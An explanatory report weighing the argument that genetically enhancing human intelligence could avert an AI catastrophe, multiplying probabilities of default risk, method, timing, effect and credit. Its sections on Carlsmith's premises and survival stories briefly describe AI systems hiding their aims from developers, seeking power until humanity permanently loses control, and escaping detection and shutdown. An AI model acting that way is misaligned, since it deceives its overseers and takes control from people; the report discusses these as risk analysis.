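# Multiplied probabilities in the argument that human enhancement could avert an AI catastrophe

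## What is the argument that smarter humans could avert an AI catastrophe?

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that humanity could improve its chances of surviving advanced AI by making people more intelligent. They are concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, including AI research. They doubt that anyone yet knows how to achieve alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. If AGI arrives before somebody solves alignment, they expect an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. They hope people much smarter than today's researchers could solve alignment or find another way to prevent the catastrophe.

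In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated how humans could lose control by comparing them to gorillas. The fate of gorillas now depends mostly on humans, and humanity's fate would likewise depend mostly on a machine more intelligent than itself.

Strong enhancement means raising a person's IQ by about 30 to 50 points over what it would have been. The average IQ is 100, and about two people in three score within 15 points of it. With 30 extra points, someone who would have had an average score would outscore roughly 98 people in 100. With 50 extra points, only about one person in 2,300 would score higher.

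Advocates call this human intelligence amplification, or HIA. One advocate, the former alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT online), avoids the word "enhancement" because he thinks it assumes a view about which traits are better. He puts most of his hope in reprogenetics, the technologies that let parents choose or change the genomes of their future children.

Iterated embryo selection is the version with the longest history in this debate. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Should we strive to engineer better humans* (2018) describes how scientists would take stem cells from donor embryos, turn them into sperm and eggs, combine these, and keep the fertilised cells with the most desirable genomes. They would then repeat the process with stem cells from the ones they kept. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective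 altruism movement, the attraction is that many generations of selection fit into a fraction of the time one child takes to grow up. The resulting children would still take the usual time to grow up.

### How the argument developed

An earlier case for cognitive enhancement, made by Bostrom and Roache (2009) in *Smart Policy*, rested on ordinary public benefits rather than AI. They cited economic models in which lead in drinking water does significant damage by lowering people's IQ by a few points, and reasoned that raising IQ by the same amount should do comparable good.

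In the same year, Carl Shulman described iterated selection, which he then called multi-generational selection, in *What is multi-generational in vitro embryo selection?* (2009). He wrote it for The Uncertain Future, a website that collected and analysed visitors' own probabilities of human-level AI, embryo selection and other developments.

Five years later, Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, worked out what selection might achieve. Their abstract covers economic outcomes and scientific progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI and where Shulman had been a research fellow, made the connection to AI when it announced the preprint on its blog. In that post, *New Paper*, MIRI (2013) suggested that iterated selection might be one of only two ways to amplify intelligence enough to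 shift the odds of getting "Friendly AI", an older name for an aligned system, before some other AGI. The other was whole brain emulation, running a copy of a human brain on a computer. MIRI acknowledged that nobody knew which way the odds would shift, since smarter people might also build unsafe AGI sooner.

Bostrom's book left open whether cognitive enhancement would help or harm. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a seminar's diagram of the book's reasoning, has one box in which enhancement prepares society for superintelligence (an intellect far beyond any human's) and another in which enhancement is too risky because it is itself a path to superintelligence.

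Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has since made the most influential version of the proposal. He and his colleague Nate Soares set it out in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think that alignment is solvable in principle, but that present researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right. Alchemists had the same problem with turning lead into gold. In most fields, people survive such mistakes and eventually correct them. With superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the first serious mistake kills everyone, so no one is left to correct it.

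Many researchers hope to hand the problem to AI systems instead. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Enhanced people would at least have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares take Einstein as their model, because he worked out general relativity from a few early pieces of evidence, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious. People a step or two smarter than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and might expect an idea to work only when it would.

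Fifty extra IQ points would turn someone headed for an average score into a very able person, but not into a von Neumann. Yudkowsky's version therefore seems to need either large gains for people who would already have scored unusually high or gains beyond the range of strong enhancement. It also assumes that the ability to notice one's own errors rises with whatever the genetic methods raise.

The proposal also depends on a halt, an enforced stop or long delay in the development of AGI. MIRI's *The Problem* treats catastrophe as the default and calls on governments to halt development. Yudkowsky and Soares say enhancement cannot run alongside an AI race, because they think many enhanced researchers might succeed if they had years or decades to work. They present enhancement as the most promising of several things to do during a halt, but call its prospects "very uncertain" and say that people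 who dislike it can still support the halt. Their case for enhancement, however, is very weak without a halt.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen says he favours amplification partly because Yudkowsky does, so their agreement should not count as two independent judgements. He also has his own reasons, chiefly that a good outcome takes more new ideas than a bad one. In *New cause area* (2026), he agrees that a pause comes first but asks what humanity would do when it ends. Using a model of when AGI might arrive, he also argues that speeding up reprogenetics is worthwhile even for people who expect AGI fairly soon. Advocates also cite the danger of extinction in response to moral and legal objections to reproductive enhancement, but this report considers only the probabilities.

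### The chain, and how to multiply along it

For a particular project (a laboratory, say, or a donor's gift to one) to avert a catastrophe in this way, five things have to be true:

- **Default:** without enhancement, an AI catastrophe is coming.
- **Method:** a method of strong enhancement works.
- **Timing:** enough enhanced adults are at work before it is too late.
- **Effect:** what they do turns catastrophe into survival.
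- **Credit:** without this project, that rescue would not have happened.

Working out the probability of all five together takes one idea from elementary probability. Suppose a traveller has to change trains. Her first train is punctual on 80 days in 100. When it is punctual she makes her connection 90 times in 100, and when it is late she makes it only 20 times in 100. The 90 per cent is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. The product rule gives the chance that both things happen:

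P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

For the traveller, the chance of a punctual first train and a successful connection is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Her overall rate of making the connection is 76 per cent, made up of 0.72 from the punctual days and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 from the late ones. If she multiplied 0.8 by 0.76 instead of 0.9, she would get about 0.61, which is too low because she makes the connection more often when the first train is punctual.

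The rule extends to any number of steps, so long as each probability assumes all the steps before it:

P(project averts catastrophe) = P(Default) × P(Method given Default) × P(Timing given Default and Method) × P(Effect given Default, Method and Timing) × P(Credit given all four)

Each factor is at most 1, so the product cannot exceed the smallest factor. High probabilities for four of the steps therefore cannot make up for a very low probability for the fifth.

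The conditions after "given" affect the estimates, including the one for Effect. Someone might be hopeful that people with 40 extra IQ points could solve alignment, partly because alignment may turn out to be fairly easy. But if it is easy, ordinary researchers will probably solve it and no catastrophe is coming by default. Effect applies only to worlds in which Default is true, and alignment is hard in a disproportionate share of those worlds. Effect should therefore probably be lower than an estimate that ignores this condition.

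The argument has no separate factor for a halt to AI research. A halt raises Timing by giving children more years to grow up, but a permanent halt would remove the default catastrophe and leave enhancement nothing to avert. The argument is strongest when a halt, or a naturally slower pace of AI research, delays AGI for a few decades but not permanently. Benson-Tilsen is referring to this case when he describes Yudkowsky's proposal as one for a world that has delayed AGI "unstably".

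### From a probability to a decision

Even a careful estimate of the product is not enough to decide whether the project is worth doing. The usual next step is to calculate the expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a day's work at the far end pays the traveller £100 and her ticket costs £60, her 76 per cent chance of getting there gives the trip an expected value of £76 − £60 = £16. She gains £40 if she arrives and loses £60 if she doesn't, and £16 is what she would average over many trips.

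So much is at stake in an AI catastrophe that even a small chance of averting one can have a large expected value. Suppose, to pick an arbitrary figure, that a donation has a one-in-a-million chance of saving the eight billion people now alive. Its expected value is 8,000 lives, not counting anyone who would live later. Few donors can do anything else that looks as good on paper. Pascal's mugging relies on the same arithmetic. In this thought experiment, a stranger persuades someone to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward that the stranger almost certainly cannot deliver. People who distrust one calculation tend to distrust the other. Humanity also goes through the arrival of AGI only once, so the results cannot average out over many attempts.

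Multiplying the probabilities of the five conditions gives only the chance that enhancement averts a catastrophe. A full expected value would also subtract the chance that enhancement causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. Benson-Tilsen, one of the advocates, thinks enhancement probably lowers the risk but says he is not sure.

### Three probabilities that people confuse

Much of the disagreement about the argument comes from people talking about different numbers. The baseline risk is the probability of an AI catastrophe if the proposed action is not taken. When the action is enhancement as a whole, this is the Default factor. By itself, it has no bearing on whether enhancement would help. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain may, because of that, also think that AGI will come before the children grow up or that even very clever people will fail to solve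 alignment. Yudkowsky is very pessimistic about the baseline and has at most modest hopes for enhancement.

The chance that enhancement as a whole averts catastrophe is the product of Default, Method, Timing and Effect. This is the relevant number for deciding whether the field should be one of humanity's precautions.

For a single donor or scientist, the product of all five factors is the probability of making a difference. Let F be the chance that the field averts catastrophe with this person's contribution, and G the chance that it does so without it. Provided that the contribution never does harm, the person's probability of making a difference is F − G, and the Credit factor is (F − G) divided by F. If other laboratories would have succeeded just as soon without the person, G is almost equal to F, and Credit is close to zero however valuable the field may be. The baseline risk for one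 donor is also a little lower than the Default factor, because it already allows for the chance that the rest of the field averts catastrophe alone.

In practice, a contribution to reprogenetics mostly speeds up the work. A donor who helps the first enhanced adults arrive a year earlier makes a difference only if that year decides whether they avert a catastrophe. For an individual donor, Timing and Credit are therefore much the same question about dates.

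## How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, so there are no past frequencies from which to estimate the Default factor. People who need a number either ask experts for an estimate or split the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each one.

### What experts estimate

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group did not publish the results of the latest round until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. About 10 per cent answered, and the team analysed 1,580 responses.

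AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent. The mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. A year earlier, 1,321 researchers answered the same question with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The commentator Richard Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that answers in the latest round varied widely, with the lowest quarter at or below 1 per cent and the highest quarter at or above 25 per cent.

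It is hard to know how well these respondents represent the field. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who do not worry about AI were less likely to open the previous survey, which would push its figures up. AI Impacts thinks it reached too few people from the companies building the most advanced systems, since those companies now publish less. The choice of sample can matter a great deal. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent.

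People who work on these dangers also give higher figures than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25 per cent, the mean 34.1 per cent and the range 5 to 95 per cent. The question covered every cause, including nuclear war, so these are not estimates of AI risk alone. Most of the people invited also already thought the danger serious.

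The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked the panel between May and June 2026 about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 2 per cent chance by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, and a 10 per cent chance if AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

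Superforecasters gave a 70 per cent chance, and experts 62 per cent, to an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Estimates of the chance of extinction vary much more. In an earlier tournament for experts and superforecasters, the 5th percentile of estimates for extinction by AI before 2100 was about one in a million and the 95th was 37 per cent, excluding seven people who answered zero.

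These outcomes are not interchangeable. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity might leave the survivors in charge of their future, and humanity could lose control permanently with few deaths. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports an estimate for harm that could be far less severe than either. More than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm, defined as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, within five years unless developers or governments add safeguards.

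Researchers have been unusually open about their estimates since September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. His former colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on a series of interviews, gives estimates of "about half" from Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at least 10 per cent from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy), and warns that people define "doom" differently. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, thinks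 10 per cent within a decade is not unreasonable, but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

Some researchers think it is unsound to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe at all. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Her objection is a good reason to distrust any single figure, but a weaker reason to put the risk near zero, since very low estimates cannot be tested either.

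### Carlsmith's six premises

A different approach is to argue step by step to a probability. The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He split the danger into six premises about what happens by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
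|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
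| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, with over $1 trillion of damage in all | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was unsure of premise 3, which is about alignment, because he did not know how hard it would be to train out unwanted power-seeking or how often a dangerous system would look good enough to use. Such a system might have to hide its aims from developers who were watching for this. His figure of 65 per cent for premise 4 is conditional on the earlier premises. He expected warning signs and large losses to make developers careful, but if premises 2 and 3 are true, companies are already tempted by systems that are dangerous to use, which makes 65 per cent more plausible. He gave premise 5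 only 40 per cent because $1 trillion of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the end of human control.

Carlsmith did not want readers to rely on his estimate of 5 per cent. When he used low and high estimates for every premise, the product ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his own best guess varied with his mood between 1 and 10 per cent. He also thought 5 per cent was slightly too low, because AI systems could take power even if one or more of the six premises were false. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, but gave no new figures for the separate premises.

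Carlsmith was also worried about the method. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so each added premise tends to lower the product. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. As a check, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is only modest reassurance, since he already knew his first answer.

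The estimate also depends on the 2070 deadline, because much of the remaining 95 per cent consists of worlds where nobody has built the relevant systems by then. Someone who now thinks premise 1 is practically certain but keeps Carlsmith's other five figures gets about 8 per cent.

### Survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin from the other end. They ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive, and find four main possibilities:

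- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** extremely powerful AI with dangerous goals exists, but people can reliably detect it and shut it down.

Humanity needs only one of these to hold. The paper compares them to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where a disaster gets through only if the holes line up. It applies the product rule to the four failures to find the chance of destruction.

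They see a serious difficulty in each story. A technical plateau would have to happen despite the money and talent now going into AI, and despite the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves. A ban would have to stop a race in which each competitor gains by continuing. They add that people do not agree on the danger, although opinion among researchers may be moving. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Alignment requires only an AI with no reason to destroy people, but even an indifferent AI may compete with them for resources or resist their control. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for a very long time, because small risks add up.

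Cappelen and his colleagues calculate how likely several imaginary people should think a catastrophe is, based on the chance each person assigns to every story, assuming the earlier ones have failed. They do not commit to one estimate.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
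| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The optimist rates each story nine times as likely as the pessimist does, which makes the pessimist's chance of destruction 6,561 times the optimist's. The paper argues that the strong optimist's position is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5 per cent. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance must also be more than 75 per cent confident in alignment or oversight to put the risk below 5 per cent.

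This construction starts from survival, but like Carlsmith's it multiplies the probabilities of several things that must all go wrong for humanity to be destroyed. The moderate optimist's 6.25 per cent is close to Carlsmith's 5 per cent. A sceptic can attack Carlsmith's argument by calling any one of its premises speculative, but this one shifts the burden of proof to the sceptic, who has to say which survival story will save humanity when each of them looks speculative too.

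The two estimates also describe different events. Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, while Cappelen and his colleagues consider thousands of years. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, but not a world where AI rules and people still live fairly freely. The definition of AI catastrophe used for the enhancement argument includes that world.

### What a high baseline risk does to the case for enhancement

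Suppose someone puts Default at 10 per cent, like the median AI researcher, and then raises it to 60 per cent after reading Cappelen and his colleagues. This would make enhancement six times as valuable to her if Timing and Effect stayed the same, but they probably would not.

One reason for a high baseline is that AGI is close, which also leaves less time for enhancement. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures for catastrophe illustrate the effect, if they can stand in for figures on AI catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid and slow progress are equally likely and accepts the median expert's figures for 2100, which are 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Her overall risk is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%. Suppose she also thinks that enhanced adults will arrive in time only if progress is slow. She might multiply 6% by a 50% chance of being in time and conclude that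 enhancement could avert a 3% risk. But five sixths of her risk comes from rapid progress, where enhancement is too late, so the correct figure is 0.5 × 2% = 1%.

If she then becomes 90 per cent sure of rapid progress, her baseline risk rises to 9.2 per cent, but the probability of a catastrophe that comes late enough for enhanced people to face it falls to 0.2 per cent. She therefore has less reason to fund enhancement, even though she is more worried about a catastrophe.

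The assumption that enhancement cannot help if AI progresses rapidly may be too strict. Even with rapid progress, the median expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100, so half the century's risk comes after 2050, when children born in the 2030s could be at work. But by then AI would have matched the best humans for twenty years, and it is not obvious what these workers could add.

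The other main reason for a high baseline is that alignment is very hard. This has a less simple effect on the argument, because difficulty hinders both enhanced and ordinary researchers. The figures below are invented, and they assume that enhanced people are at work in time, that failure to solve alignment means catastrophe, and that enhanced people succeed wherever ordinary researchers would have.

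| Alignment is | Ordinary researchers succeed | Enhanced researchers succeed | Default | Effect | Default × Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy | 90% | 99% | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Hard | 10% | 40% | 90% | 33% | 30% |
| Nearly impossible | 0.1% | 1% | 99.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Effect is the share of the ordinary researchers' failures that enhancement would turn into successes. It falls as alignment gets harder, while Default rises. Their product is largest at intermediate difficulty, where most ordinary researchers would fail but better ones could solve the problem.

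Critics say that enhanced people would probably fail too, and advocates reply that everyone else is even more likely to fail. Both can be right. In the last row, enhanced researchers are ten times as likely to succeed as ordinary ones, but the gain is less than one percentage point. Yudkowsky's case relies on the middle row, so how much he should expect from enhancement depends on how far alignment is beyond the abilities of present researchers.

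Risk can also be high because developers are careless or in a hurry. Carlsmith expected the less responsible to use dangerous systems and others to follow for fear of falling behind. If a company causes a catastrophe by skipping a safeguard that already exists, better alignment research would not have prevented it. Enhanced people could help in that case only by changing what companies and governments do, for instance by bringing about a halt to AI development.

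## Can enhancement make people much more intelligent?

The Method factor is the chance that some technique can raise people's intelligence by 30 to 50 IQ points. IQ leaves out much of what people mean by intelligence, but Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* uses it for the practical reason that a trait that is hard to measure is also hard to increase. Companies already offer embryo selection, a weak form of reprogenetics.

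### The best of ten embryos

Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, and almost all of them have tiny effects. Geneticists estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and intelligence test results of very large numbers of people. Adding up the estimated effects of all the variants a person carries gives a polygenic score, which roughly predicts that person's test result. Embryos can be scored the same way. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, so a couple can pick the one with the highest score.

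Compared with picking an embryo at random, the expected gain is

Gain in IQ points = E(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here n is the number of embryos, and E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread, and for IQ it is 15 points. R² is the share of the variation in IQ across the population that the polygenic score predicts. The formula halves R² because a couple's embryos are siblings, and a polygenic score has about half as much variance among siblings as in the population.

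Suppose a couple has ten embryos and picks the one with the highest genetic score for IQ, using a score with an R² of 0.15. The highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Siblings vary about half as much genetically as the general population, so one standard deviation of the score among the embryos predicts a difference of √(0.15/2), or 0.274, standard deviations of IQ. A standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so the expected gain is 1.54 × 0.274 × 15, or about 6 points. Strong enhancement requires at least five times as much.

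| Embryos | R² = 5% | R² = 15% | R² = 20% | R² = 40% | R² = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| 100 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 17 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 13 | 15 | 22 | 34 |

Each extra embryo adds less to the expected gain in IQ, so choosing from a thousand gives only about twice the gain of choosing from ten. Even with a score that predicted IQ perfectly, choosing from ten embryos would add only 16 points. With an R² of 15 per cent, a couple would need trillions of embryos to expect a gain of 30 points. According to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, one IVF cycle typically yields about five embryos, and some that look healthy never lead to a birth. Embryos also differ less when the parents are genetically similar, which reduces the gain from selection.

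### How good the scores are

*Embryo selection*, an online analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, put the gain from ten embryos at about 3 IQ points. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated about 2.5 points from five embryos, which corresponds to an R² of around 4 per cent. They stressed that results vary widely around the average. In large families, the child with the highest polygenic score for height was the tallest only a quarter of the time. This variation matters to parents, but less to the enhancement argument, which depends on averages over many children.

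Scores have improved a lot since then. The highest figures in work from 2025 and 2026 are for a commercial score that a company's researchers built mainly from UK Biobank, a large British research database. It predicted 16.4 per cent of the variation in a short reasoning test among people of European ancestry, whereas earlier scores had predicted at most 10 per cent. Some of that could reflect advantages that whole families share, so the researchers also compared 4,642 pairs of siblings and found an equivalent figure of about 13 per cent.

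The reasoning test has only 13 questions, and the scores of people who take it twice correlate at just 0.61. Genes affect underlying ability but not luck on the day, so the researchers corrected for this noise and got an R² of about 20 per cent. The formula gives about 6 points from ten embryos without the correction and 7 with it.

The company keeps its algorithm secret, so outsiders cannot verify the headline result, as the journal's editors acknowledged. One of the paper's three reviewers recommended rejecting it because of the secrecy. The score also works less well for people of other ancestries. It kept about 66 per cent of its effect among African American children and 59 per cent among East Asian American children, which would reduce a 7-point gain to between 4 and 5 points.

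The geneticist Sasha Gusev doubts that scores can improve much further. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, published in The Infinitesimal before the company's result, he took 14 per cent as the most that a score built from common genetic variants could predict among siblings. That would limit the gain from choosing among ten embryos to 6 points. If the tests behind his figure were as noisy as UK Biobank's, the corrected ceiling would be about 23 per cent, or 8 points, and the company's score is already close to that ceiling. Including rarer variants could raise it, since recent whole-genome studies suggest that common and rare variants together explain 33 to 40 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability. But even at 40 per cent, the gain from ten embryos would be only 10 points.

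A small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. If a million children who would have averaged 100 gained 7 points each, the number scoring above 145 would rise from about 1,350 to about 5,700. But people that intelligent already exist, and Yudkowsky's version of the argument requires more than a larger number of them.

### What would have to be invented

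Embryo selection is limited because a couple chooses only once, from a handful of embryos. Iterated embryo selection repeats the choice. If each round added 6 IQ points, five rounds would add 30 and eight would add nearly 50. The gains per round would eventually shrink, because selection gradually uses up the genetic variation and repeatedly crossing one couple's descendants would cause inbreeding. Starting with embryos from many couples avoids the inbreeding, but the child then inherits little from any one couple.

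Benson-Tilsen also has hopes for chromosome selection, which would let a couple choose between the two chromosomes in each of their pairs. Each parent has 23 pairs, so there are 46 choices. Suppose that all chromosomes are the same length and stay whole, and that the score has an R² of 20 per cent. The value of a single chromosome then varies with a standard deviation of 15 × √(0.20/46), about 1 IQ point. Picking the better of two adds 0.56 of a standard deviation, so 46 choices add about 25 points. With an R² of 40 per cent they would add about 36. If anyone could sort the chromosomes, a couple's own might therefore be enough to reach the lower end of strong enhancement.

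Iterated selection depends on in vitro gametogenesis, the growing of eggs and sperm from stem cells, which biologists have done in mice. The process is difficult partly because the DNA in eggs and sperm carries chemical marks that an embryo needs in order to develop, and ordinary stem cells do not have the right ones. Benson-Tilsen thinks reprogenetics is already fairly close to technically feasible, and says the remaining work is mostly stem-cell biotechnology. All the large gains depend on that remaining work.

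The other route is to edit the embryo's DNA directly. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated the possible effects of editing many variants at once, concentrating on disease. Editing ten variants might cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5 per cent to under 0.6 per cent. They think the same techniques could conceivably produce large changes in intelligence one day.

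Raising intelligence would take many more edits. Visscher and colleagues say that a single variant usually shifts a trait by less than about 1 per cent of a standard deviation, or 0.15 IQ points. At that rate, a 30-point gain would take at least 200 edits and a 50-point gain more than 330. The edits would also have to change the variants that cause differences in intelligence. A polygenic score can predict well using variants that merely sit near the causal ones, because people tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. Editing those nearby variants would not raise intelligence and may do harm elsewhere. Geneticists know very few of the causal variants for common diseases with certainty, though Visscher and colleagues expect this to change within a generation.

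Visscher and colleagues say editing on this scale is not feasible now. They believe that in about 30 years it may be possible to edit tens or hundreds of variants that cause common diseases, but call it highly uncertain whether this will ever be practical or desirable. In reply, Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell argue in *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025) that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain.

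The most recent experiments support the cautious side. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* describes results that Dieter Egli's team published in September 2026. The team used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, on three genes in human embryos. In some experiments every cell had the intended change and the embryo seemed to develop normally. But the editor sometimes deleted large pieces of chromosomes, and it kept making changes as the embryo grew, so different cells ended up with different DNA. Egli says the method is not yet safe to use for having a child.

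Making 200 edits would carry a much higher risk of error than making three. If each edit independently had a 99 per cent chance of success, only 13 per cent of embryos would have no errors. Scientists could do much better by editing stem cells in stages, checking the DNA after each stage and growing eggs or sperm only from cells without errors. But this too needs in vitro gametogenesis, so selection and editing could easily fail together.

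### Would the predictions hold so far out?

Even if the cell biology works and people can give a child any polygenic score they choose, the child may not be as intelligent as the score predicts.

By the company's corrected figures, one standard deviation of polygenic score corresponds to about 6.7 IQ points. To raise a child's IQ to 30 points above average, parents would need to raise the child's score by about 4.5 standard deviations, to a level that about one person in 250,000 reaches naturally. A 50-point increase would require 7.4 standard deviations, and probably nobody in history has had a score that high.

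The predictions hold up well within the range that researchers can observe. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found no sign that the relationship stops being linear, even among people three standard deviations from the average. Those at the top end were about one to two standard deviations ahead in cognitive and educational outcomes as adults. Linearity outside the observed range is an assumption.

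More predictive scores would increase the gain and require less extrapolation. At an R² of 40 per cent, each standard deviation of score corresponds to 9.5 IQ points, so a gain of 30 points takes 3.2 standard deviations, just outside the range the researchers observed. A gain of 50 points still takes 5.3 standard deviations.

Visscher and colleagues give several reasons why large genetic changes could cause harm. Most variants affect more than one trait, and it is very hard to predict what an unprecedented combination would do to a developing embryo, which might not survive. Variants with large effects tend to be rare, which suggests that natural selection has been removing them because big changes are usually harmful. But Visscher and colleagues also note that the effects of variants mostly add up, both in human studies and in selection experiments on other species. One precaution they suggest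 is using only combinations of protective variants that already occur in living people, but for intelligence this would rule out the largest gains.

Enhancement may also have side effects. Carmi Lab warned in 2019 that genetic tendencies towards higher IQ are associated with higher risks of anorexia and autism. The company's researchers looked for such effects across 20 psychological traits in American children and found mostly benefits, with slightly fewer autistic symptoms among children with higher scores. This is reassuring about ordinary differences between people, but weak evidence about a child with a higher score than any in the sample.

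Gusev doubts that geneticists understand even ordinary differences in intelligence. He cites a UK Biobank analysis in which variants that seemed to raise their carriers' IQ tended to go with lower IQ in the carriers' children, through their influence as parents. He doesn't take this result literally and suspects that an unknown bias is distorting the data. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem, so the company's sibling result is stronger evidence than its headline figure.

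### Changing adult brains

Some people who want strong enhancement would rather enhance adults, who could help sooner than children who still have to grow up. The candidate methods include drugs, gene editing in the brain, stem cell transplants and devices that connect the brain to a computer. Benson-Tilsen accepts this reasoning and says he would probably leave reprogenetics to join an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but he doubts that adult methods would be faster without one.

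His main reason is the difference in available evidence. Billions of people with different genomes have already been born, so geneticists can learn which variants matter without running an experiment. Nobody has comparable data about changing an adult brain. A researcher who tests an intervention on a volunteer might wait a year for a single result, and practice on the tests would make even that hard to interpret. Animal experiments help little, because no good measure of animal intelligence carries over to people.

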